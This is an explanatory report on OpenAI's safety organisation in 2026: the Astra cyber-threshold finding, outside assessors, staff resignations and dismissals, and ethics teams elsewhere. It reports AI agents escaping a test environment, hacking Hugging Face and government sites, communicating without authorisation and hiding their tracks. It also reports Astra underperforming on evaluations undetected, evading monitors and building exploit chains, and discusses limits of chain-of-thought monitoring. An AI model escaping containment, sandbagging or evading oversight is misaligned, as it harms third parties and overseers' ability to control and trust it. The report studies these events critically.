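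OpenAI and the newspaper agree that different senior people are responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether the people doing the work still form a team. Neither has published a staff list or organisation chart that would settle this. In its reply, OpenAI did not dispute the report that Scandinaro had changed jobs, and nobody has reported layoffs.

OpenAI and the newspaper may even be describing the same arrangement. A team normally has a shared manager and a shared plan of work. Jain manages all the leaders OpenAI mentioned, but she is also responsible for the rest of Safety Systems. The spokesperson did not name anyone below her whose job was to coordinate the three subjects, as Scandinaro's presumably had been. OpenAI's description is more accurate if someone has that job, but the newspaper was right in substance if the leaders work separately and coordinate mainly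 through Jain, even if the team keeps its name.

This matters most for dangers that span more than one field. The Framework gives the example of a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods. Such a model might get past OpenAI's sandboxes (closed environments for running risky software) and monitoring, which would undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. A biology specialist could then rely on test results that a model had tampered with, while the cyber specialists might understand the flaw without realising which biology results it affected.

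There is also a case for dividing the work. The Next Web points out that a central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who sit with the engineers can influence what they build. Mark Chen makes a similar argument for merging safety with research. The case for dividing the work is most convincing in biology and hacking, where good judgment takes years of specialist knowledge.

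The Framework would not stop OpenAI from closing the team. The 2023 version gave the Preparedness team the technical work and required it to report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 version does not name the team, and makes the group responsible for overseeing the policy in partnership with the leader of the safety organisation. The team used to supply evidence for the group to judge, so The Next Web overstates its role in writing that a named team was responsible for deciding whether a model had reached a critical threshold.

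Changes in those two posts may matter more than what happened to the team. Heidecke led the safety organisation until July, and Agarwal had chaired the group. OpenAI has identified Jain as head of safety, but the current chair of the group is not publicly known.

### The Astra slowdown

OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold for the first time about a week after the reported disbanding. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. In April 2025, less than seventeen months earlier, the critique had called this threshold "extremely high".

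Under the cautious standard of "cannot rule out," OpenAI tightened security without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous, and it went public within about a day of reaching its conclusion. Further tests soon removed most of the doubt. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so staff built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported.

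Experts also tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI reported that Astra built an attack that, when the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

OpenAI's public posts do not identify who decided to release Astra. The four it published between 7 August and 3 September use "we" throughout, and none mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. Under the Framework, the group should have judged whether Astra had crossed the threshold, and Altman or his designate should have made the final decision to release it. That is probably what happened, but it is an inference from the rules. It is also unknown whether the group recommended a longer delay than the company took.

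The Framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level. OpenAI instead paused only the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. On 18 August, it wrote that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

OpenAI could argue that this was enough, because it announced new requirements together with the finding, and the halt need last only until the company has specified them. But nobody outside can check this against the policy, because the Framework describes safeguards and security controls in detail only for the High level. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected, but did not promise, to update the document before any of its models became Critical. It evidently did not do so, since eleven days after the Astra finding it was still writing that it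 "will evolve" the Framework. The company was therefore working out the rules for its most dangerous category while it had a model in that category.

As a new precaution, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

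OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities, and planned to give more defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that, as OpenAI acknowledged, the limits also prevent some businesses and government agencies from finding and repairing their own weaknesses while attackers are using AI too.

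OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected, though OpenAI stressed that it found this mostly by instructing the model to evade its monitors. Even so, a model's score on a dangerous-capability test is less reassuring if the model can hide what it can do.

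The episode is fairly good evidence that OpenAI kept its ability to test for cyber risk. The first announcement relied on evaluations from the preceding few days, after the Preparedness team had reportedly closed, and staff then quickly built a new test. The episode is weaker evidence about the division of work by subject, because a cyber leader should be able to handle a cyber threshold alone. A better test of that division would be a model whose hacking ability cast doubt on its biology results, because somebody would have to see both problems at once.

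### The outside assessors

OpenAI also began to let outsiders examine some of its safety work. On 12 September Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Ten days later, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company published four areas and seven principles for the evaluators' work, including time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them.

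OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations are to study OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They publish their own reports, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, planned to send staff to OpenAI's offices for six weeks from early December to study how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The staff would have access to a handful of models, including at least one used only inside the company, and could read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI provides equipment and computing power but does not pay Transluce.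 OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if such restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the Framework treats Critical models as dangerous even during development. If Transluce had found a problem in Astra in early August, it could not have told the public until after the release.

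The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly. This partly addresses the worry that directors hear only what OpenAI's managers choose to pass on, since the committee will have at least one account of the company's alignment tests that those managers did not write.

Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

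Neither project is a substitute for the Preparedness team. Both concern how models behave and how well OpenAI can detect bad behaviour, while the team's central task was to test how much damage a model could do in biology, hacking or AI research. Apollo's work is the closest to the team's, because a model that hides its abilities can make any of those tests misleading.

It is easier to judge whether OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased with the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. But he thought the company appeared to be retreating from the pledge, because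 its announcement presented the pilot as meeting different commitments, made under a White House accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

He hoped the pilot would be a step towards fuller access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not yet settled the details.

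## Staff who said publicly why they left or were dismissed

Bakalar, Achiam and Heidecke left OpenAI without publicly criticizing the company. Other employees did criticize it in 2026, most of them after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself for long periods, whereas a chatbot mostly answers one message at a time. A large group of agents that OpenAI was testing left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack, the most serious by its agents, in July. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents also hacked into other companies, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks,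 according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, examine its internal records of the attack. They published a detailed report in late August, though they called their investigation "brief".

By early October OpenAI was searching 50 petabytes of records for other unintended activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had just told the New South Wales government that agents had accessed a state website, the sixth Australian government site it had given notice about, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

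People who kept their jobs were worried too. In July, after the attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. 394 of the signatures came from OpenAI staff, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published after the company dismissed them.

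The petition is better evidence than any single resignation of how widespread concern was inside OpenAI. But signing it was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job, and the signers did not necessarily think OpenAI was careless. An engineer might believe that OpenAI is as careful as its competitors and that all of them are moving too fast. Sam Altman later backed a call from Anthropic's chief executive for the industry to slow down.

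### Warnings before the attack

Two OpenAI employees had warned top executives in emails months earlier that they were worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), published on 29 September. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The newspaper also reported that independent researchers had found several security flaws at OpenAI, which at first dismissed their findings. OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on the problems people reported.

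These emails are some of the strongest evidence from inside the company, because reporters saw them and the employees wrote them before anyone knew what would happen. A former employee describing the same period later may sincerely remember being more worried than they were.

The newspaper wrote that executives ignored the warnings, but "overruled" may be more accurate, since they gave the release date as a reason. That is arguably worse than overlooking an email while busy, because it means they considered the warnings and decided that the date mattered more.

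Better monitoring would not necessarily have prevented the attack. It might have alerted staff sooner without keeping the agents inside the test environment. Executives at a company this size presumably also receive many warnings about problems that never occur, which newspapers have little reason to report. Still, the two employees were worried about the testing of new models, where the problem arose, and OpenAI has since made better monitoring one of its main promises.

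The executives' answer also fits the complaints about pressure to ship that Wired had reported in August. Altman said in mid-September that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). If the account of the emails is right, OpenAI had put its release schedule ahead of safety at least once.

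### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson made a broader criticism when he resigned. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). In three and a half years at the company, he was responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to 爱范儿's Chinese commentary *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

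Robinson was therefore in a good position to know which risks OpenAI had found before each release and what it had told the public about them. He also bears some responsibility for the system he criticises, because he helped to write the company's main safety rules, though he now thinks that rules are not enough.

Robinson set out his reasons in an essay that *The Atlantic* published on 3 October. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". The company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson objected that learning this way requires failures, and that these are getting bigger as the models become more capable. He added that the industry has only coarse ways to measure how well a model's behaviour matches human values, so developers cannot be confident of finding the problems in advance.

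Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working and did not blame them. He thought the problem was that they were sprinting from one launch to the next. Jan Leike had made a similar complaint about products and safety in 2024, but Robinson could point to a serious incident. He wrote that an environment where such things happen was no place to develop artificial minds that could become smarter than people.

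### Whether trial and error becomes more dangerous

Robinson's main argument is about a race between two rates. The expected harm from a model in a year is

number of failures × average harm per failure.

Better safeguards reduce the number of failures, while greater capability tends to increase the harm per failure. In the invented figures below, the company halves the number of failures with every new model. The harm per failure triples with each model in one case and grows by half in the other.

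| Model | Failures a year | Total harm if each failure does three times as much harm as before | Total harm if each failure does one and a half times as much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 × $1m = $8m | 8 × $1m = $8m |
| Second | 4 | 4 × $3m = $12m | 4 × $1.5m = $6m |
| Third | 2 | 2 × $9m = $18m | 2 × $2.25m = $4.5m |

The company's safeguards improve equally fast in both cases. Its staff could truthfully report that failures had fallen by three-quarters, but in the first case the total harm would have more than doubled. So OpenAI's record of fixing problems doesn't refute Robinson, because it doesn't show whether the fixes keep up with the growth in the harm a failure can cause.

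Nobody has measured these rates for OpenAI's models. The Hugging Face incident suggests that the harm from a failure is growing, since a chatbot that gives a bad answer cannot break into a company. But it is one incident, and the smooth growth in harm shown in the table is an assumption. Robinson's argument is most convincing when a single failure could do irreparable damage, because trial and error only works if people can recover from the errors.

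Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a statement in which OpenAI explains its case for iterative deployment. The company used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump, so it made sense to treat early systems with great caution, and OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2 over concerns about malicious uses. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If that is right, OpenAI argues, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and releasing models also gives society time to adapt.

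This argument works well for many of the problems ChatGPT has caused. Laboratory tests would probably not have revealed how attached some users become to a chatbot over several months. A company that kept its models secret until it thought they were perfect might also release something much more powerful to people who had never dealt with anything like it. The argument is weaker if capabilities jump, or if a model can do serious damage before anyone has learned the relevant lesson.

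The agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped during OpenAI's own testing, so the attack did not result from releasing a product too early and could have happened even if OpenAI had stopped releasing models. This counts against treating the incident as proof that iterative deployment has failed, but it hardly helps the company, because OpenAI is supposed to find problems safely during testing. Robinson's complaint about haste covers both testing and release.

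### The comparison with nuclear power

Robinson argued that AI companies should work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human mistake does not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

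The value of several layers depends on how they fail. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which misses one dangerous event in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss only

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

of the dangerous events. But safeguards often share a weakness. If, in one case out of a hundred, staff in a hurry set up all three badly, the overall failure rate rises to about 1.1%, or eleven times as high. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would bring it down only to about 1.0%.

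A launch date can put pressure on the people who run the tests and build the monitoring, and on the managers who review the results, all in the same week. That is a good reason to write about culture, as Robinson did, and not only about particular safeguards. Robinson also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aeroplanes, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. Hiring such people would be a fairly cheap way to begin improving the culture.

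OpenAI had done some work of this kind. Jasmine Wang, one of the three employees it dismissed shortly before the essay appeared, had helped to lead its programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators have relied on safety cases for decades.

The comparison is limited because engineers understand reactor physics well and can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Robinson's own point about coarse measurements strengthens this objection, because an extra layer of protection helps little if nobody knows what it should detect. Some AI models also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which a reactor doesn't do.

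Nuclear plants are also slow to build. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, who have examined plans to power AI data centres with nuclear energy, note that such projects often take ten to twenty years, which they describe as out of step with the pace of AI. If a model took even ten years, one that OpenAI began in 2016 would only now be ready. Robinson's comparison is about work habits, so it does not commit him to a delay that long, but more careful planning would take time. Bakalar had drawn the opposite lesson from the nuclear industry, that alarm can hold back a useful technology.

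One possible compromise between the two positions is that OpenAI is right to learn from failures but lacks somebody outside the company who can investigate them and insist on changes. The comparison is with aviation, which became safe partly through trial and error, as airlines and manufacturers changed their practices in response to investigations of serious crashes. Independent bodies carry out many of those investigations, and regulators can ground an aircraft.

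Robinson similarly wrote that stronger incentives for safety would have to come partly from outside OpenAI. He wanted the discussion to go beyond specific rules and laws to the way people at AI companies work, a broader argument than the proposal for new regulation suggested by the headline of Chen (2026), *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

### OpenAI's reply and doubts about Robinson

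Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, answered that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He said OpenAI was strengthening the security of its research and testing environments, training models to complete tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators and improving its live monitoring.

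Recent events support some of this. OpenAI had slowed its work on Astra in August, and in the week of Robinson's essay it shelved the launch of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI will always put a launch first. But most of the improvements Pusateri listed dealt with weaknesses that the summer's incidents had exposed, so they are also examples of the method Robinson described. The statement did not address Robinson's point about hiring people from industries with better safety records.

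Some readers questioned Robinson's motives. One wrote on X that people who leave an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and have sold, and a commenter on Hacker News joked that Robinson had made enough money to speak freely, according to 爱范儿. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), a post about his interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, included the question "Is This Our Reliable Narrator?" in its title. Robinson acknowledged in the essay that he had hired a public relations firm, but wrote that the decision to speak was his alone.

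It is reasonable to ask for disclosure of shares, though the incentive could work either way. Wealth makes it easier to resign, but a former employee who still owns shares loses money if the criticism does lasting damage to the company. His motives matter little for the parts of the essay that readers can judge for themselves, such as the comparison with nuclear power, but more for his description of daily life at OpenAI, where readers depend on his word. The emails reported by The New York Times are useful support for that description, since two other employees had faced the same pressure to release models on time.

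Robinson wondered in the essay whether he should have stayed to fight for bigger changes. He concluded that he and his colleagues had been too busy to consider such changes, let alone make them. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He could judge the safety team's culture well, but probably had less insight into the rest of such a large company.

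### The dismissal of three safety staff

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. News reports have not connected the dismissals with Robinson's resignation, although the two stories broke within three days of each other.

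On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They also posted short accounts of what OpenAI had told them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and NPR report the posts.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer |
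|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Research on monitoring models; METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
| Wang | Safety cases | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked |
| Balesni | Tests of alignment; agreements with other companies on keeping models monitorable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

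Korbak said that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Wang wrote in the letter that the two inboxes appeared as one, so she could not tell which messages were meant for her. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI said on 1 October that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. On 9 October it called their conduct a "significant breach of trust", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), and said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.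 OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was, who received it or which rule each person broke.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Neither disputes that OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate, so some contact with METR was legitimate. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which were to give outside assessors the access it had promised, keep its models monitorable and let safety staff speak openly with outside experts. In an internal memo OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

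They dispute whether the three broke the rules and, if so, whether that was the real reason OpenAI dismissed them. Balesni called the company's explanation a pretext and wrote that it had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

### Why the rules were unclear

Korbak and Balesni's work made this kind of trouble fairly likely. Many AI models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. This practice, called chain-of-thought monitoring, stops working if the written reasoning no longer reflects what the model is doing, or if developers adopt designs that let the model reason without words. Such designs might be more efficient, so a company that avoids them could fall behind if its competitors don't.

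Balesni was trying to get several companies to make commitments together, so that none would lose out. But negotiating limits on a technology requires discussing it, and the details may be trade secrets. On 1 September, The Information published an article on a supposedly less monitorable technique behind Astra. The three were evidently suspected of being the source, because they denied it in their letter. They argued that the leak had damaged their own work on the agreements.

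Korbak had a similar difficulty. An investigator needs candid answers from people who are also supposed to protect the company's secrets. The three wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies during it.

They wrote in their defence that Korbak had "made every effort" to act within OpenAI's policies, and that Balesni had acted in good faith and within the company's norms at the time. Neither statement rules out a breach of a written policy. Both accounts could be partly true if the two men followed their teams' habits and those habits were looser than the rules. OpenAI would then have had grounds to correct them, but dismissing them without a warning would still look harsh. Dismissal would be much easier to defend if the two men knowingly passed on secrets that METR or the other companies did not need.

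Wang's case is different because it did not involve outside organisations. If her account is complete, she made a small mistake and reported it at once, which is what most companies ask their staff to do. OpenAI has claimed repeated violations by the three, so it may know of something she left out. It could presumably describe the violations in general terms without revealing secrets.

Joshua Achiam made the same point, although he had left on friendly terms and praised OpenAI under oath in May. He wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that it mattered greatly what kind of information the three had allegedly mishandled and whether it justified such a drastic step. He criticized how OpenAI explained the dismissals but did not take the researchers' side on the facts.

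Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the petition publicly calling for slower development, and there is no public record of the company dismissing others over it. This is weak evidence against the claim that OpenAI punishes people for speaking out. Wang had coined the term "pacing" that gave the petition its name, but she says the reason OpenAI gave her was the email. For the other two, contact with outsiders is a more plausible cause than their opinions. That would still worry anyone whose safety work depends on such contact.

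The dismissals could discourage safety work even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Employees who know only that a colleague lost their job over something to do with METR can't tell what to avoid, such as sending a particular file, so they may stop answering METR's questions or leave them to the lawyers. The three wrote that their former colleagues had already become afraid to speak. This is their own impression, and they had an interest in saying so, but such fear is a predictable result of dismissing people for reasons that only a small group knows.

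### What happened afterwards

The three feared above all that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict outside assessors much more tightly. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, and in November it named METR as one of its four outside assessors, along with Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found. This counts against the idea that the company dismissed the three to get rid of outside scrutiny, though dropping METR after so much publicity would have been embarrassing.

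The second part of their fear looks better founded, because at least one assessor has far less than the employee-like access Altman promised in September. OpenAI might have imposed the same restrictions anyway to protect its trade secrets.

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a lawsuit, a reinstatement or a finding by any of the bodies that received the letter. The three had also asked OpenAI to explain clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations, but it has not done so publicly. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. The Safety and Security Committee could still examine the evidence in private and say publicly whether it supported the decision. That would resolve much of the dispute without disclosing anything confidential.

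### Resignations over advertising and military work

Two people had resigned earlier in the year for reasons unrelated to the Hugging Face incident. Zoë Hitzig left in February over advertising in ChatGPT. According to SiliconANGLE, she expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles and did not object to advertising in itself, but she thought the revenue would later give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. People's intimate conversations with the chatbot, she thought, could then help advertisers manipulate them. Altman has defended advertising as a way to offer better models to people who cannot afford a subscription. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, resigned in March over an agreement to supply AI to the US Department of Defense, according to NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).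 She accepted that AI had a role in national security, but thought OpenAI had announced the deal before properly considering limits on the surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human authorisation. OpenAI replied that its red lines ruled out both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

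## How other companies have employed ethicists

Before OpenAI, other technology companies had also lost ethics staff and then described ethics as everyone's work. Google, Microsoft and Meta each closed or reorganised an ethics team between 2020 and 2023 and said the work would continue. Some of it did, mostly where specific employees were still assigned to it.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta from 2020 to 2023

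Margaret Mitchell founded the Ethical AI team in Google's research division and later led it with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had shown that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The team could publish research and advise colleagues, but it had no formal power to stop a launch. In 2020 the two leaders and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they learn from internet text. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees, and the head of AI research said it ignored too much relevant work. Gebru replied with conditions for staying. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation, though she says the company fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell the following February, saying she had moved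 confidential files out of its systems.

Google kept the team, put its responsible AI work under Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, and said in 2021 that it planned to double the number of people working on it. In 2018 the two women and their colleagues had proposed model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. AI companies now publish something similar with most important models, including the launch reports that David Robinson oversaw at OpenAI. Outsiders can easily see when a company fails to publish such a document, which helps to keep the practice going. It is much harder to judge how much the dispute harmed Google's research, because outsiders don't know about critical papers that nobody dared to write.

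Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to particular products. A reorganisation in October 2020 cut the team from about 30 members to about seven. An executive told the team at the time that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers, according to a recording that Platformer obtained. Microsoft closed the team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

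The Microsoft team could recommend changes but could not insist on them. It warned that an image generator built on OpenAI's technology might let users copy the styles of living artists and cost those artists income. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft began testing the product without adopting the remedies they had suggested, though the company said it had made changes. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said that more people in its product teams now worked on responsible AI. Former members said the company had lost the group that showed product teams how the rules applied to what they were building.

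Meta set up its Responsible AI team in 2019 and split it up in November 2023. The Information reported that most of the staff would move to generative AI products and the others to AI infrastructure. Business Insider had earlier reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before its proposals could take effect. A Meta spokesperson said the staff would continue to support responsible AI work across the company, but Meta has published little that would allow anyone to check. Bakalar was Meta's chief ethicist until 2025, yet the company's internal rules permitted chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children.

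### Philosophers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The companies that build the most capable models have since begun to hire philosophers. Benjamin Sutherland, who covered the trend for *The Economist*, said in Arizona Public Radio's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026) that he could not get good figures on how many. But he thought they held fairly senior positions, because they write the documents that shape how the models behave.

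Anthropic's ethicists are the best documented. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and former OpenAI research scientist, leads the team that shapes the character of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. She is also the primary author of Claude's constitution, which sets out what Anthropic wants the model to value. She told Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, that the constitution is meant to explain Claude's position in the world so that the model can "use good judgment in difficult cases". Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, as he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

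Most corporate ethicists have to persuade product teams one at a time. Askell has an advantage because Anthropic uses the constitution in training and says that its content directly shapes what Claude does. If that is right, a change to the text affects every product built on the model. The constitution doesn't give her control over decisions such as which customers Anthropic accepts or when it releases a model, and there is no public sign that she can hold back a launch.

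Anthropic also employs people to study model welfare, the question of whether an AI system has interests that deserve moral consideration. Kyle Fish became its first full-time employee on the subject when he joined the alignment science team in September 2024, according to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*. He later produced what the podcast interviewer Luisa Rodriguez calls the first systematic welfare assessment of a leading AI model. In some of his experiments, conversations repeatedly drifted towards Sanskrit terms, spiritual emojis and long silences. This is poor evidence of experience, because a model trained on human writing could produce such text without feeling anything.

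Later assessments also have a more practical purpose. *Model Welfare*, a summary of the company's published report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives two reasons for doing them. The model might have experiences that matter, and distress, or something like it, might lead the model to misbehave. The second reason is relevant even to engineers who think machine consciousness is nonsense. Researchers found, for instance, that internal signs of negative emotion sometimes came before the model cheated on a task.

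The work has also affected customers. According to Elgan (2026), in *Is AI conscious?*, the welfare research led Anthropic to announce a ban in October 2026 on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Elgan, a technology columnist, thought it irrational to treat AI personhood as an open question. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run Microsoft's AI division, raises a more serious objection in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He argues that AI systems are not conscious, and that a model trained to think it might be could come to expect rights and become very hard to control. He states the first claim with more confidence than the science allows, but the second doesn't depend on it, since a model could act on a false belief about itself. Critics can find both Anthropic's position and the people responsible for it, whereas OpenAI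 has made only its position public.

Anthropic has divided up the subjects that Bakalar reportedly covered alone. Askell's team works on how the model should behave, and Fish works on consciousness and welfare. A third group studies how Claude affects people's thinking and relationships and uses the results to change the product, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. Both Anthropic and OpenAI spread ethics across several research teams, but only Anthropic has publicly assigned the main subjects to particular people or teams.

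Those people also work inside the research organisation. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists developing Claude's persona among the alignment team's tasks, and Fish joined the same part of the company. OpenAI chose a similar structure for safety in July 2026, with the same strengths and weaknesses.

Google DeepMind has employed philosophers for longer, but less is publicly known about what they can decide. Daily Nous (2026), a news site for the philosophy profession, names Iason Gabriel and Adam Bales among them, and The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* adds Henry Shevlin. Their subjects range from political philosophy to animal cognition, and one of the philosophers runs "moral imagination" workshops in which engineers turn ethical concerns into concrete changes, according to Humanists Australia's *Philosophy Matters*. These workshops can reach many engineers early in a project,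 but the engineers and their managers decide whether anything changes afterwards.

Counting philosophers is a poor way to compare companies. Sam Altman had spoken of consulting moral philosophers on ChatGPT's rules, but The Week repeats the claim as OpenAI having employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed them. That is hard to reconcile with the report that Bakalar was the company's only dedicated ethicist. An outside philosopher can give excellent advice on a draft and never learn what the company did with it.

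### What gives ethics staff influence

*Owning Ethics* (2019), by Metcalf, Moss and boyd, examines how much ethics staff can change. It draws on interviews with 17 people at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and large offices in California. Most had some responsibility for ethics in their job, and the researchers called them "ethics owners". In corporate language, an owner oversees a piece of work across the organisation, usually without being the only person responsible for it. A company can therefore have an owner for ethics and still expect every team to do some of the work. Under this definition, OpenAI's statement that ethics has no single owner implies that no one person oversees it across the company.

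Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and observed about 40 hours of talks and industry events. The interviewees mostly found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but lacked support from senior leaders. A former ethics worker said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when an ethical problem threatened to delay a launch.

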